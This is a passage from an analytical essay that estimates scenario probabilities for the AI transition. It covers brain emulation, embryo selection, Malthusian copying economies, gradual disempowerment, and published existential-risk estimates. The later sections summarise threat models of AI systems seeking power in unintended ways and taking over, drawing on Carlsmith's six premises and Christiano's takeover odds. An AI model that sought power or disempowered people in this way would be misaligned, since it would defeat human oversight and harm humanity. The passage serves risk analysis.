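The Nordhaus version gives about 22% with the poll's dates and again about 5% with the recent ones. More of its runs fail, but more of the successes come before 2040, when machine intelligence might not exist yet. With the exponential curve, the estimates fall to about 8% with the poll's dates and well under 1% with the recent ones.

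The 5% estimate is sensitive to what happens if machine intelligence has not arrived by 2045, which nobody has measured. If the remaining 10% represents a century in which it never arrives, the estimate rises to about 8%. If the chance that it still hasn't arrived keeps shrinking as fast as it did between 2032 and 2045, the estimate falls to about 3%. About 85% of the original 5% comes from worlds without machine intelligence in 2040, so a better estimate depends mostly on understanding what those worlds are like.

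The calculation has two more serious flaws. It treats the two arrival dates as independent, but both technologies need powerful computers. Suppose emulation will arrive in either 2050 or 2080 and machine intelligence in either 2040 or 2070, with equal chances. If the dates are independent, emulation comes first a quarter of the time, when it is early and machine intelligence is late. If cheap computers make both early and expensive ones make both late, emulation never comes first. A treaty that stopped AI research but allowed brain research would instead delay machine intelligence without delaying emulation.

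The second flaw affects only the poll-based answer. The poll counted emulations as machine intelligence, so its dates are too early for *designed* machines and the 33% is too low. If a quarter of the poll's probability at each date belonged to emulation, the answer would be about 43%. That correction is crude, but it shows that a well-informed person in 2011 could have considered emulation a serious contender.

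### What experts expected

The same poll asked how closely the first human-level machine intelligence would resemble a human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 thought something extremely close to biology, such as an emulation, was most likely. Another 12 chose a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 chose a completely artificial one. With so few answers, Sandberg and Bostrom could not distinguish this from an even three-way split.

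A quarter of the respondents chose emulation, but that is not the same as the group giving it a 25% probability. If all 32 people had given emulation 30% and the other two options 35% each, nobody would have chosen it. Several respondents did take emulation seriously enough to name it when asked for a milestone that would indicate that human-level machine intelligence was within five years. Their answers included emulations of a dog and of a monkey.

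In Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, 46% of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence selected whole-brain emulation from a list of research approaches, but none of the most-cited AI authors did. Overall, 29% of respondents selected it, compared with about 48% for cognitive science and 40% for artificial neural networks.

These percentages aren't odds either, because respondents were asked which approaches might contribute the most to human-level machines and could select several. Someone could select emulation because they thought brain scans would help AI designers, while giving a finished emulation almost no chance of arriving first. The zero is still striking, since a person who expected emulation to arrive first would very likely have selected it. The most-cited authors were also mostly AI specialists, with no particular knowledge of brain scanning.

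A more recent survey, Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), did collect probabilities, though on the slightly different question of what type the first digital mind will be. Caviola and Saad define digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. In February and March 2025, 67 participants, including philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds, divided 100% among the possible types.

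| First digital mind | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning system | 50% | 47.1% |
| Brain simulation | 15% | 18.0% |
| Another type | 10% | 12.2% |
| None, ever | 20% | 24.5% |

Participants gave a median probability of 88% that a brain simulation could have experiences, compared with 70% for machine learning systems. They still put brain simulation well behind machine learning in the odds of coming first, because they expected it to arrive late. Some mentioned the failure of earlier simulation projects and the much larger sums going into machine learning, and one thought emulations would come first only if attempts to create conscious machine learning systems stalled.

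The 15% can't be used directly as the chance that brain emulation reaches human-level intelligence first, because it concerns which kind of conscious machine comes first. A designed machine could surpass people at every task without feeling anything. Another answer in the survey allows a rough estimate. The median participant gave a 27.5% chance that the first digital mind would precede artificial general intelligence, and a 73% chance that anyone would ever create a digital mind. Dividing the first by the second suggests that a digital mind, if one is ever created, has a 38% chance of coming before general intelligence. If that applied equally to brain simulations, the chance of one coming first would be 38% of 15%, or about 6%. Since participants expected simulations to come later than other digital minds, the real figure should be lower.

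This is a rough calculation from medians, which may not match any one person's beliefs. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds important. Still, the result is much closer to the 5% from the recent dates than to the 33% from the poll.

A few people have given odds on this exact question. In the comments on the prediction market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, one person put the chance of emulation arriving before any other artificial general intelligence at around 3%, and the chance of that happening by 2053 at about 1%. The market itself is conditional on no artificial general intelligence, so it excludes scenarios in which another form of it arrives before emulation. Its price could therefore be far above 3% without contradicting the commenter.

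### Hanson's case for emulation

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known defender of the view that emulation will come first. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by emulations, or "ems". In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. These figures estimate how useful the book will be, not how likely its scenario is.

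The 10% and 30% figures don't give a firm probability that the book's assumptions hold, partly because both are lower limits. Dividing the first by the second gives one third, but this assumes the book is useless whenever its assumptions fail. Much of what Hanson writes about workers who can be copied might also apply to designed machines. If the analysis informed 5% of situations even in futures without emulations, the same two figures would imply a probability of only 20%.

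Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves its own book and that emulation meets this standard. An interviewer reports in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. Neither figure is his probability that emulation comes first.

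Hanson's argument about the order is clearer than his numbers. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he estimates that emulation will arrive within roughly a century, but says this date isn't central. Even if emulation took many centuries, he would expect it before human-level AI of the ordinary kind, which should take centuries at past rates of progress. In 2024, he still expected emulations to come before other cheap general AI, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*.

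Hanson based the estimate for ordinary AI on informal conversations with experienced researchers. He asked how far their own fields had come in the past twenty years, and they typically answered 5% to 10% of the way to human level. At 5% every twenty years, the whole distance would take 400 years.

Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers in favour of these conversations, while accepting optimistic dates for emulation from a few futurists without asking any neuroscientists. He also thought progress should speed up as more money went into AI. Hanson had replied to this in the book with a study of research funding and crop yields, which Alexander considered weak evidence about software.

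Alexander has clearly been right on this part of the dispute. If the field had still needed a few centuries in 2016, models would not have been leading a quarter of Anthropic's research work by 2026. Hanson's argument that emulation would come first relied on AI progress being very slow, so it loses most of its force even if everything he says about emulation is correct.

The other part of the dispute is whether people can copy a brain without understanding it. Hanson compares emulation to moving old software onto a new computer. A programmer can write an emulator of the old machine and run the software on it without knowing how the software works. To emulate a brain, engineers would need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the brain as a whole produces thought.

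Alexander replies that engineers usually succeed without copying biology. They built cars without artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* adds that modelling the parts of the brain would probably teach AI designers enough to build a brain-like machine before anyone finished an exact copy. The commenter who gave emulation 3% similarly argues that, to come first, an emulation project would have to check that all its parts behaved correctly before anyone else used the same knowledge to create a simpler design.

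This seems to be the stronger argument, because it applies even if brain research goes well, but it has a gap. In the comments on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that scanning and computing might become good enough for emulation while neuroscience remained very poor. AI designers would then have little knowledge to borrow, and emulation could produce a sudden jump. Another participant compared this to picking the lock on a box of advanced technology, where better lockpicks produce nothing until the lock opens.

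Anyone assigning these odds also has to decide how to classify partial copies. Bostrom distinguishes high-fidelity emulations from distorted ones and from generic ones, which might be humanlike without reproducing any particular person. Here, "emulation" means a program that behaves like the original, so a generic brain-like program goes in the row for designed machines. Someone who counted it as an emulation could reasonably give the emulation row several times the probability.

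### Brain mapping in 2025 and 2026

Scanning has improved faster than many people expected. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an earlier report estimated that mapping all the connections in a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would have needed to run continuously for about five years just to collect the images, which would fill about 500 petabytes. The article puts the whole job at about five years and $100 million. One reason is expansion microscopy, in which researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells it up to twenty times. Its author once found the idea of emulation absurd, but changed that view after a year of research and a 175-page report.

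A human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain. At the same cost per neuron, a human brain map would cost about $100 billion, so the price would have to fall another hundredfold to reach $1 billion. Such a drop is quite possible over a few decades, but the need for it makes a complete human scan before the mid-2030s unlikely.

An emulation also needs more than a map of the connections. Biologists have long known how all the neurons in the worm *C. elegans* connect, and there are only about 300. But when Alexander reviewed Hanson's book, attempts to simulate the worm had still not produced anything that its developers would confidently compare to the real animal. A wiring diagram shows which cells can influence each other, but not how strongly, or how the connections change as the animal learns. In Sandberg's model, this is the neuroscience problem, which cheaper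 microscopes only partly solve.

The field is also tiny. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation. More money could quickly enlarge the field, and AI could do much of the work of tracing neurons and fitting models to them. But AI would help most once it is close to human level, when it is probably too late for emulation to come first. Progress in using AI for brain research is therefore likely to bring emulation sooner while lowering the odds that it arrives first.

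Brain emulation could still affect the outcome if it arrives second. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence and whether it could then reduce the risks of the transition. On a grid with a row for each technology that could arrive first and a column for each outcome, this possibility would affect the odds across the row for designed machines.

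For the emulation row, about 2% to 5% by 2100 seems reasonable on this evidence. The calculation with recent dates gives about 5% if emulation is possible in principle, or 4% for a reader who gives that an 80% chance. The 10% in the invented tables earlier now looks high, unless the reader expects a long halt to AI. A 15% chance of a halt that lasts most of the century, with a 40% chance that emulation arrives during it, would alone contribute 6%. The 40% should probably be lower, because a government worried about machine intelligence might well ban emulations too.

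### Biological enhancement

For enhancement, the calculation starts with how much smarter people could become. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated this in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). In embryo selection, a laboratory tests the genes of a couple's IVF embryos, and the couple chooses the one with the highest predicted intelligence.

| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
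|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | Less than 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | Less than 130 |

Each single-generation figure is the standard deviation of the genetic differences between siblings, about 7.5 IQ points, multiplied by the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws typically exceeds the average. For ten embryos that number is about 1.54, which gives a gain of 11.5 points. For a hundred it is 2.51, so the extra ninety embryos add only about 7 points.

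These gains assume the laboratory can read the relevant genes perfectly. With an imperfect test, the gain is proportional to the square root of the share of genetic variation the test captures. A test that captured a fifth of that variation would yield about 45% of the full gain, or roughly 5 points from ten embryos.

*The Guardian* reported in October 2024 that an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was already offering to screen embryos for intelligence. According to the report, the company charged up to $50,000 for 100 embryos, and its managers spoke of gains of more than six IQ points. Most couples have far fewer than 100 embryos to choose from.

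A gain of 6 points, or even 24, would make an average child somewhat brighter than average, but many people are already much brighter than that. If millions of parents used the technique, there would be more exceptional scientists, but the map's enhancement row requires minds beyond today's human level, which gains of this size would not produce.

Only repeated selection could plausibly get there. Laboratories would have to make eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the chosen embryos, combine them, and select again, so that a generation took months instead of decades. Even then, the largest numbers in the table, such as a gain of 130 points (almost nine standard deviations), mean very little. Readers in the 2014 discussion pointed out that IQ tests become unreliable at the extremes, and that the normal curve may not hold six standard deviations from the mean.

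The wait for the children to grow up lowers enhancement's odds the most. An embryo selected in 2030 would become a working scientist in about 2055. The recent dates used above give about an 8% chance that machine intelligence will still not have arrived by then. If we very generously assume a 30% chance that someone will use repeated selection by 2030 and that it works, enhancement comes first with a probability of 30% × 8%, or about 2.5%, even ignoring competition from emulation. With the dates from the 2011 poll, the same calculation gives 14%. Faster methods, such as drugs or gene editing in adults, would avoid the delay, but no known drug comes close to the required effect.

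Enhancement may matter more for its effect on the odds in the other rows. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that smarter people would speed up progress in general, including towards machine intelligence and emulation. The Uncertain Future treated enhancement the same way.

A map can include this effect through conditional probabilities. Suppose a reader gives enhancement a 20% chance of noticeably accelerating research before machines reach human level, and gives a direct singularity a 60% chance without this help and a 70% chance with it. The overall probability of a direct singularity is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 70%, or 62%. Enhancement adds 2 percentage points to the singularity row, about as much as a reader could reasonably assign to enhancement's own row. Even the 20% is hard to defend now that the forecast dates for human-level AI are so close, because children selected as embryos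 in 2026 will still be in school in 2040.

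## Odds of a Malthusian outcome

Brain emulation probably won't come first, but a Malthusian outcome could happen without it. The outcome requires only workers that are cheap to copy, and designed machines might fit that description as well as emulated brains do. Robin Hanson's version of the argument, which he worked out for emulations, is the easiest to follow.

### How copying lowers wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she might agree if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. If wages were well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning would apply to each further copy. Each would add to the supply of contract lawyers and lower their wage, until the wage reached the lowest income at which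 she would still agree to another copy.

Many emulated people might refuse to live on so little, but the argument holds even if only a few accept. If one emulation in a million kept accepting, and its copies doubled every month, they would equal the rest of the population after 20 months. Hanson expects lenders to speed this up by seeking out capable people who will work for very little, since they are the most likely to repay.

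Hanson told Gizmodo that competition would push the pay for each type of job down to

wage = hardware + (training cost / number of trained copies) + extra payoff,

where the extra payoff is whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. With a million copies, the training cost almost vanishes and hardware is nearly all that remains. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

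In an invented example, a million people each earn $80,000 a year from work and, on average, another $80,000 from land and other assets that nobody can make more of. Four times as many workers would halve the wage, as in a standard economic model in which labour receives half of all income. The cost of a copy covers a year of hardware, electricity and training.

| Yearly cost of one copy | Workers | Income of a person who owns nothing | Average income per person, with assets |
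|---|---|---|---|
| No copies yet | 1 million | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| $40,000 | 4 million | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| $10,000 | 64 million | $10,000 | $650,000 |
| $1,000 | 6.4 billion | $1,000 | $6.4 million |

If the cost starts at $80,000 and halves every two years, the economy gets from the first row to the last in under 13 years. Total income grows 80-fold, while the wage falls to an eightieth of what it was. Later inventions would raise the wage only temporarily, as in the old Malthusian trap, but with copying in place of births. If an invention doubled what every worker produced, the wage would rise to $2,000, and people would make copies until the workforce had quadrupled and the wage was back at $1,000.

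### People with and without capital

In the example, owners do well because billions of workers make their land more productive. Someone who owns nothing and needs $10,000 a year to live could just get by in the third row, but would starve in the last one without help. The economist Bryan Caplan considered a perfect software substitute for human labour on Econlib (2013) and reached a similar conclusion, that output per person rises but people who own only their labour lose. Caplan's slogan for the result, in *What the Future Holds*, is "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who was optimistic about population growth. In 1994, Hanson advised readers to prepare by buying shares and property, and by looking for ways to sell part of their future wages.

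Economists sometimes argue that people will always have a comparative advantage in some task, meaning a task where they are least bad compared with machines. Matthew Barnett replies in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that this guarantees people will have something worth trading, but not that it will buy them enough food.

Rising wages in the near future would be weak evidence against the argument. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson argues that wages rise at first, because machines do only a few jobs and make the remaining human work more valuable, but can fall once machines do most jobs. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme scenario for 2030 in which wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, which is still far above subsistence.

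### What competition might select for

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson extends the argument to a whole society. As *Book Review* describes it, trillions of emulations earn just enough to rent their hardware, and most are copies of a few exceptionally able and hard-working people. An emulation might take a holiday every day while a thousand copies, made each morning, work for 24 hours before their employer deletes them, so each copy remembers a life of constant holidays. Hanson expects emulations to be happy, partly because employers would copy people who like to work.

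Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways prolonged competition might end that happiness. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the most successful workers do nothing but drab, repetitive tasks, and humour, friendship and art die out because they aren't profitable. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", emulations hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make their decisions. Emulations that insist on doing these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually there might be no conscious minds left to benefit from an immensely rich economy.

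People also joke, dance and write poetry to display qualities that are hard to observe. Bostrom doubts that this will make such activities last, because an auditor could inspect a future mind directly, much as lenders today rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches.

Minds that enjoy life could run out of resources and disappear. They could also survive without declining in number while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom considers even this a disaster, because their competitors would use up resources that could have supported many more worthwhile lives.

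A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise complete minds, but its economy would then grow more slowly than its rivals'. If two economies started at the same size and one doubled every 11 months while the other doubled every 10, the second would be about 1,000 times as large as the first after 92 years. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control this kind of evolution, because it would have no outside competitors. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine or a widely shared moral code that enforces itself. Bostrom admits that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

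Bostrom does not claim that either scenario is the default. The argument assumes that competition lasts long enough for small differences in efficiency to add up and decide the outcome, but it might end sooner. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance. A struggle for resources could then end with a winning coalition that protects some of the minds that enjoy life.

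### Displacement without copied brains

Recent versions of the argument replace emulations with ordinary AI systems. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In this model, wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, a result close to Hanson's formula.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine the political consequences in *Gradual Disempowerment*. About 60% of US GDP now goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so most companies have to serve people to make money. Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments working in their citizens' interests, and that it would fade if AI did the work. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue,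 which have less reason to listen to their citizens. Culture could drift too, since an ideology that harmed its human followers could still spread among AIs.

This could happen without any AI rebelling. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities. People who own nothing would face absolute disempowerment in a Malthusian world.

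Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who feared losing their place would organise and fight back, perhaps long before AI could replace them, and the trend might slow, reverse or end in open conflict. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring about the final outcome. Resistance works best while the economy still needs workers who can strike and the army still needs soldiers who can refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of leverage to weaken. If Jedlička is right that people would react early, the outcome depends on whether they use that leverage to win lasting protection.

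### Limits on copying and shared ownership

If a government tried to limit copying, people would have strong incentives to cheat. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 a year, as in the last row of the example, and the government wants to keep the wage at $20,000. It would have to cap the workforce at 16 million, a quarter of 1% of what the market would produce, and each illegal copy would earn $19,000 a year more than it cost. In 2008, Hanson predicted "a sprawling, unruly black market" unless enforcement was global and draconian. He had also argued in 1994 that delaying the change would make it more sudden and more unequal, because hardware would be cheaper by then.

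Hanson probably underrates how well a single country could enforce a ban on copying. Billions of illegally copied workers would need data centres and power stations, which are hard to hide. Rival countries are a bigger problem, since one that allowed copying could outgrow those that banned it.

Redistribution looks more promising for people. In the last row, a 1% tax on income from assets would raise $64 billion, or $64,000 for each of the million people. The same money divided among 6.4 billion workers would come to $10 each. A larger guaranteed income for every copy would also fail because, as Bostrom argues, people could keep making copies to claim it until the programme went bankrupt.

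In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even if their wages collapse, because they will have other income. The essay comes from Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation, but the arithmetic is sound if people own enough capital or governments share the proceeds. The assumption that governments will share them is less secure. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution makes people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a related danger, a static society in which those who own capital when AGI arrives become a permanent ruling caste.

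### Caplan's doubts about Hanson's premises

Caplan thinks employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find, so he considers talk of emulations' love lives silly. He estimated on Econlib (2016) that at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong in that case. He also doubts that simulated people would be conscious or that the economy could ever double in a year, let alone a month.

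These doubts do not weaken the wage argument much. Workers who want little besides work would drive wages down faster, unconscious workers would compete just as hard, and slower growth would delay the outcome. But the doubts strongly affect whether the outcome would be bad.

Caplan's warning about conflict is more troubling for Hanson. Caplan argues in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that human-like emulations living at high speed could turn a small risk of conflict per generation into a very large one for people. If emulations live 1,000 times as fast as people, 1,000 of their generations pass during one human generation of 25 years. A 0.1% risk in each would add up to 63%. But the total would be at most about 8% over the one or two years that Hanson expects the era of emulations to last. Hanson replies to such fears that violence is rarer between groups that live, work and trade together,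 so people should integrate emulations into society.

### Estimating the odds

Few of these authors give the outcome a probability. Barnett comes closest, in an article for Epoch AI, with a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. A straight line between these figures gives about 56% by 2100. He thinks new technology may keep wages up for many years but not indefinitely. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

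Barnett's 56% is the probability that human wages fall below subsistence, but a Malthusian outcome depends on what most minds earn, human or not. If copies are cheaper to run than people, a Malthusian outcome would also push human wages below subsistence, so on Barnett's estimate its probability is at most 56%.

Breaking a Malthusian outcome into conditions shows how wide the range of odds is. The figures below are illustrative and assume that machines or emulations able to do nearly all human work have arrived. The figure for each condition also assumes that the conditions above it are met.

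| Condition | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying is cheap | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Competition persists | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| No authority limits copying | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Most minds live at subsistence | 3.6% | 24% | 68% |
| Ownership does not spread the gains | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| Most people are poor as well | 0.4% | 8.4% | 48% |

Spreading ownership among people doesn't prevent a Malthusian outcome, because the copies outnumber them. It only determines whether people share the copies' poverty, which is why the table has two totals.

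The second and third conditions are connected. If Bostrom is right, no government can limit copying for long while it has rivals, so the third condition should get perhaps 90% once the second holds. That change alone raises the middle estimate from 24% to 43%. With a 90% chance that such workers arrive by 2100, the unconditional figures are 22% and 39%. The high column gives 62%, which is too high to be consistent with Barnett's estimate.

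In these figures, every AI worker counts as a mind. The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 70% chance that machine learning systems could have experiences. Someone who counts only conscious workers might therefore lower the 22% to about 15%, or further, since a system that could be conscious might not be. A probability between 15% and 40% by 2100 seems defensible, and the range comes mostly from disagreement about politics and consciousness rather than about technology.

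### How authors classify the same world

Hanson asks readers to judge the world of emulations from the point of view of its residents, who mostly value their lives. Caplan calls the future Hanson describes very bright for biological people, though he thinks that if the emulations were conscious, their lives would be hard or even hellish. Barnett expects wages to collapse eventually but is still broadly optimistic about human welfare.

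Scott Alexander sees the same world as a step toward something worse. *Book Review* describes a battery company that replaces its workers, inventor and chief executive with software, then sells only to other automated companies. An economy of such companies could keep growing without serving anyone. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, and consider it an enormous loss of potential even if living standards never fall. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people would be unlikely to survive long after such a loss.

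This disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether people would keep their property, and partly about values. A lack of consciousness in the workers could make the outcome better or worse. If they feel nothing, Caplan's world has rich people and no suffering machines. But if unconscious workers gradually take over everything, the result is Bostrom's empty economy, in which no one is conscious.

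Counting a Malthusian outcome as a catastrophe can change a map's totals without changing any forecast. The earlier grid had 16% for catastrophe and 11% for a Malthusian outcome. A reader who considers every Malthusian world a catastrophe would add the two and report 27% for catastrophe, while Hanson could agree with that reader about the probability of every event and still report 16%.

To avoid this, a mapmaker can split the Malthusian column by whether people keep their wealth and political influence, and let readers judge each part. In the middle column of the table of conditions, the Malthusian outcome gets 24 percentage points, of which 15.6 are for cases where people escape poverty. A reader who objects only to human poverty would add the other 8.4 points to the catastrophe total, and one who shares Bostrom's concern about lost potential might add all 24.

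## Odds of existential catastrophe

More people have published odds of an existential catastrophe, informally called "p(doom)", than of any other case on the map. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists estimates for AI alone that range from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Yudkowsky). The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they were answering different questions.

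### Estimates that cover every cause

Bostrom's 2002 paper divides existential disasters into four kinds. In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, people live on but never reach posthumanity, so a permanent technological standstill counts even if everyone lives comfortably. In a *shriek*, people reach posthumanity but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything people value.

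Bostrom's minimum of 25% covers all four kinds of existential catastrophe. He called it a subjective opinion and did not calculate it. The 2002 paper sets no deadline, but in 2009 he restated the figure as the risk "in this century", which is a much stronger claim. Leslie's 30% over five centuries covers only human extinction, so it excludes futures in which people survive with ruined prospects.

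The philosopher Toby Ord gave a fuller account in *The Precipice* (2020), with a separate estimate for each cause over the next hundred years.

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
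| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The separate causes add up to 19%, slightly more than Ord's overall estimate of one in six (17%), because of rounding and because a simple sum counts some futures twice. The difference hardly matters, since Ord thinks each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. AI accounts for more than half of the total, so the total depends heavily on the AI estimate. A reader who accepts every other row but puts AI at 1 in 100 would get about 10%.

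### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-documented estimate for AI comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He considers one route to catastrophe by 2070, in which people build capable AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, and humanity permanently loses control to them. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
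|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
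| 5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith leaves a 20% chance that premise 2 is false, mainly because collections of specialised tools might do the work, leaving few people in need of an AI that makes plans. He finds premise 3 especially hard to judge. It may be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but the premise concerns only the circumstances a system actually meets, and penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. On premise 4, he expects smaller failures to give early warnings, but doubts that every developer will heed them. He gives premise 5 only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

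Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI that don't satisfy all six premises. He also tried to guard against the biases of many-step arguments by compressing the six premises into three, at 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to his six-premise estimate, but the check is weak because he was already used to the longer version. When he entered optimistic and then pessimistic values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

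In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them changed. Doubling premise 3 to 80% would raise the product to 10.3%. Smaller increases in five premises would have a similar effect, since 75%, 90%, 50%, 70%, 45% and an unchanged 95% multiply to 10.1%. A breakthrough in making AI safe should greatly reassure someone who had doubled premise 3, but it would matter less to someone who had slightly raised most of the premises.

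"More than 10%" is also only a lower limit. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post of Carlsmith's draft, warned that giving a lower limit without an upper one leaves readers unsure what the author believes and anchors them to the lowest number. On a scenario map, "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 35%, and the probabilities of all the scenarios can't be made to sum to 100% until the author picks a figure.

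The 65% estimate for premise 1 by 2070 now looks far too low, because forecasts made in 2026 put AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks only years away. Raising it to 95% and leaving the other original figures alone gives a 7.5% chance of existential catastrophe. The other figures should probably change too, because there is less time to make AI safe if it arrives decades earlier.

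### Christiano's overlapping probabilities

Carlsmith broke one catastrophe into steps. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, instead estimated several overlapping outcomes. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his figures:

- He gave an AI takeover a 22% chance. This consists of 15% for systems that people build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build in turn.
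- He gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. AI takeover accounts for 11 points of this, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, for 9.
- He gave a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. This consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

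The three headline figures overlap, but their parts can be rearranged into cases that exclude one another.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die within the ten years | 11% |
| AI takes over without that result | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die within the ten years | 9% |
| No takeover or mass death, but an irreversibly damaged future | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

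The first two rows add up to the 22% for takeover, the first and third to the 20% for mass death, and the first four to the 46% for a ruined future. Reporting the 46% as Christiano's estimate for human extinction would more than double his figure for mass death, because in 26 of those 46 points most people are still alive after ten years. Reporting the 22% as his total risk would leave out more than half of the probability he gives to a ruined future.

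Estimates of different outcomes are easily confused. Growiec and Prettner put Christiano's p(doom) at about 50%, after explaining that the term typically refers to human extinction within the twenty-first century. The closest number in his breakdown is 46%, and it is not an estimate of extinction this century. They also describe Ord's one in six as the probability of extinction by 2100, although Ord's estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe over a full hundred years.

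The 54% is the probability that nothing irreversible has gone wrong, so it can include bad futures. One commenter on Christiano's figures imagined a dictator who uses AI to rule for a thousand years, after which humanity gets another chance. That future would be terrible, but it would still belong in the last row.

Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Given that imprecision, it matters little whether the total is 46% or 50%. The difference between the 46% and the 20% still matters, because they are estimates for different events.

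### What surveys and forecasting platforms show

Small differences in wording matter in surveys too. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked each AI researcher one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They had asked two of these questions in 2022.

| Cause and period in the question | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
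| Future AI advances, no deadline | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
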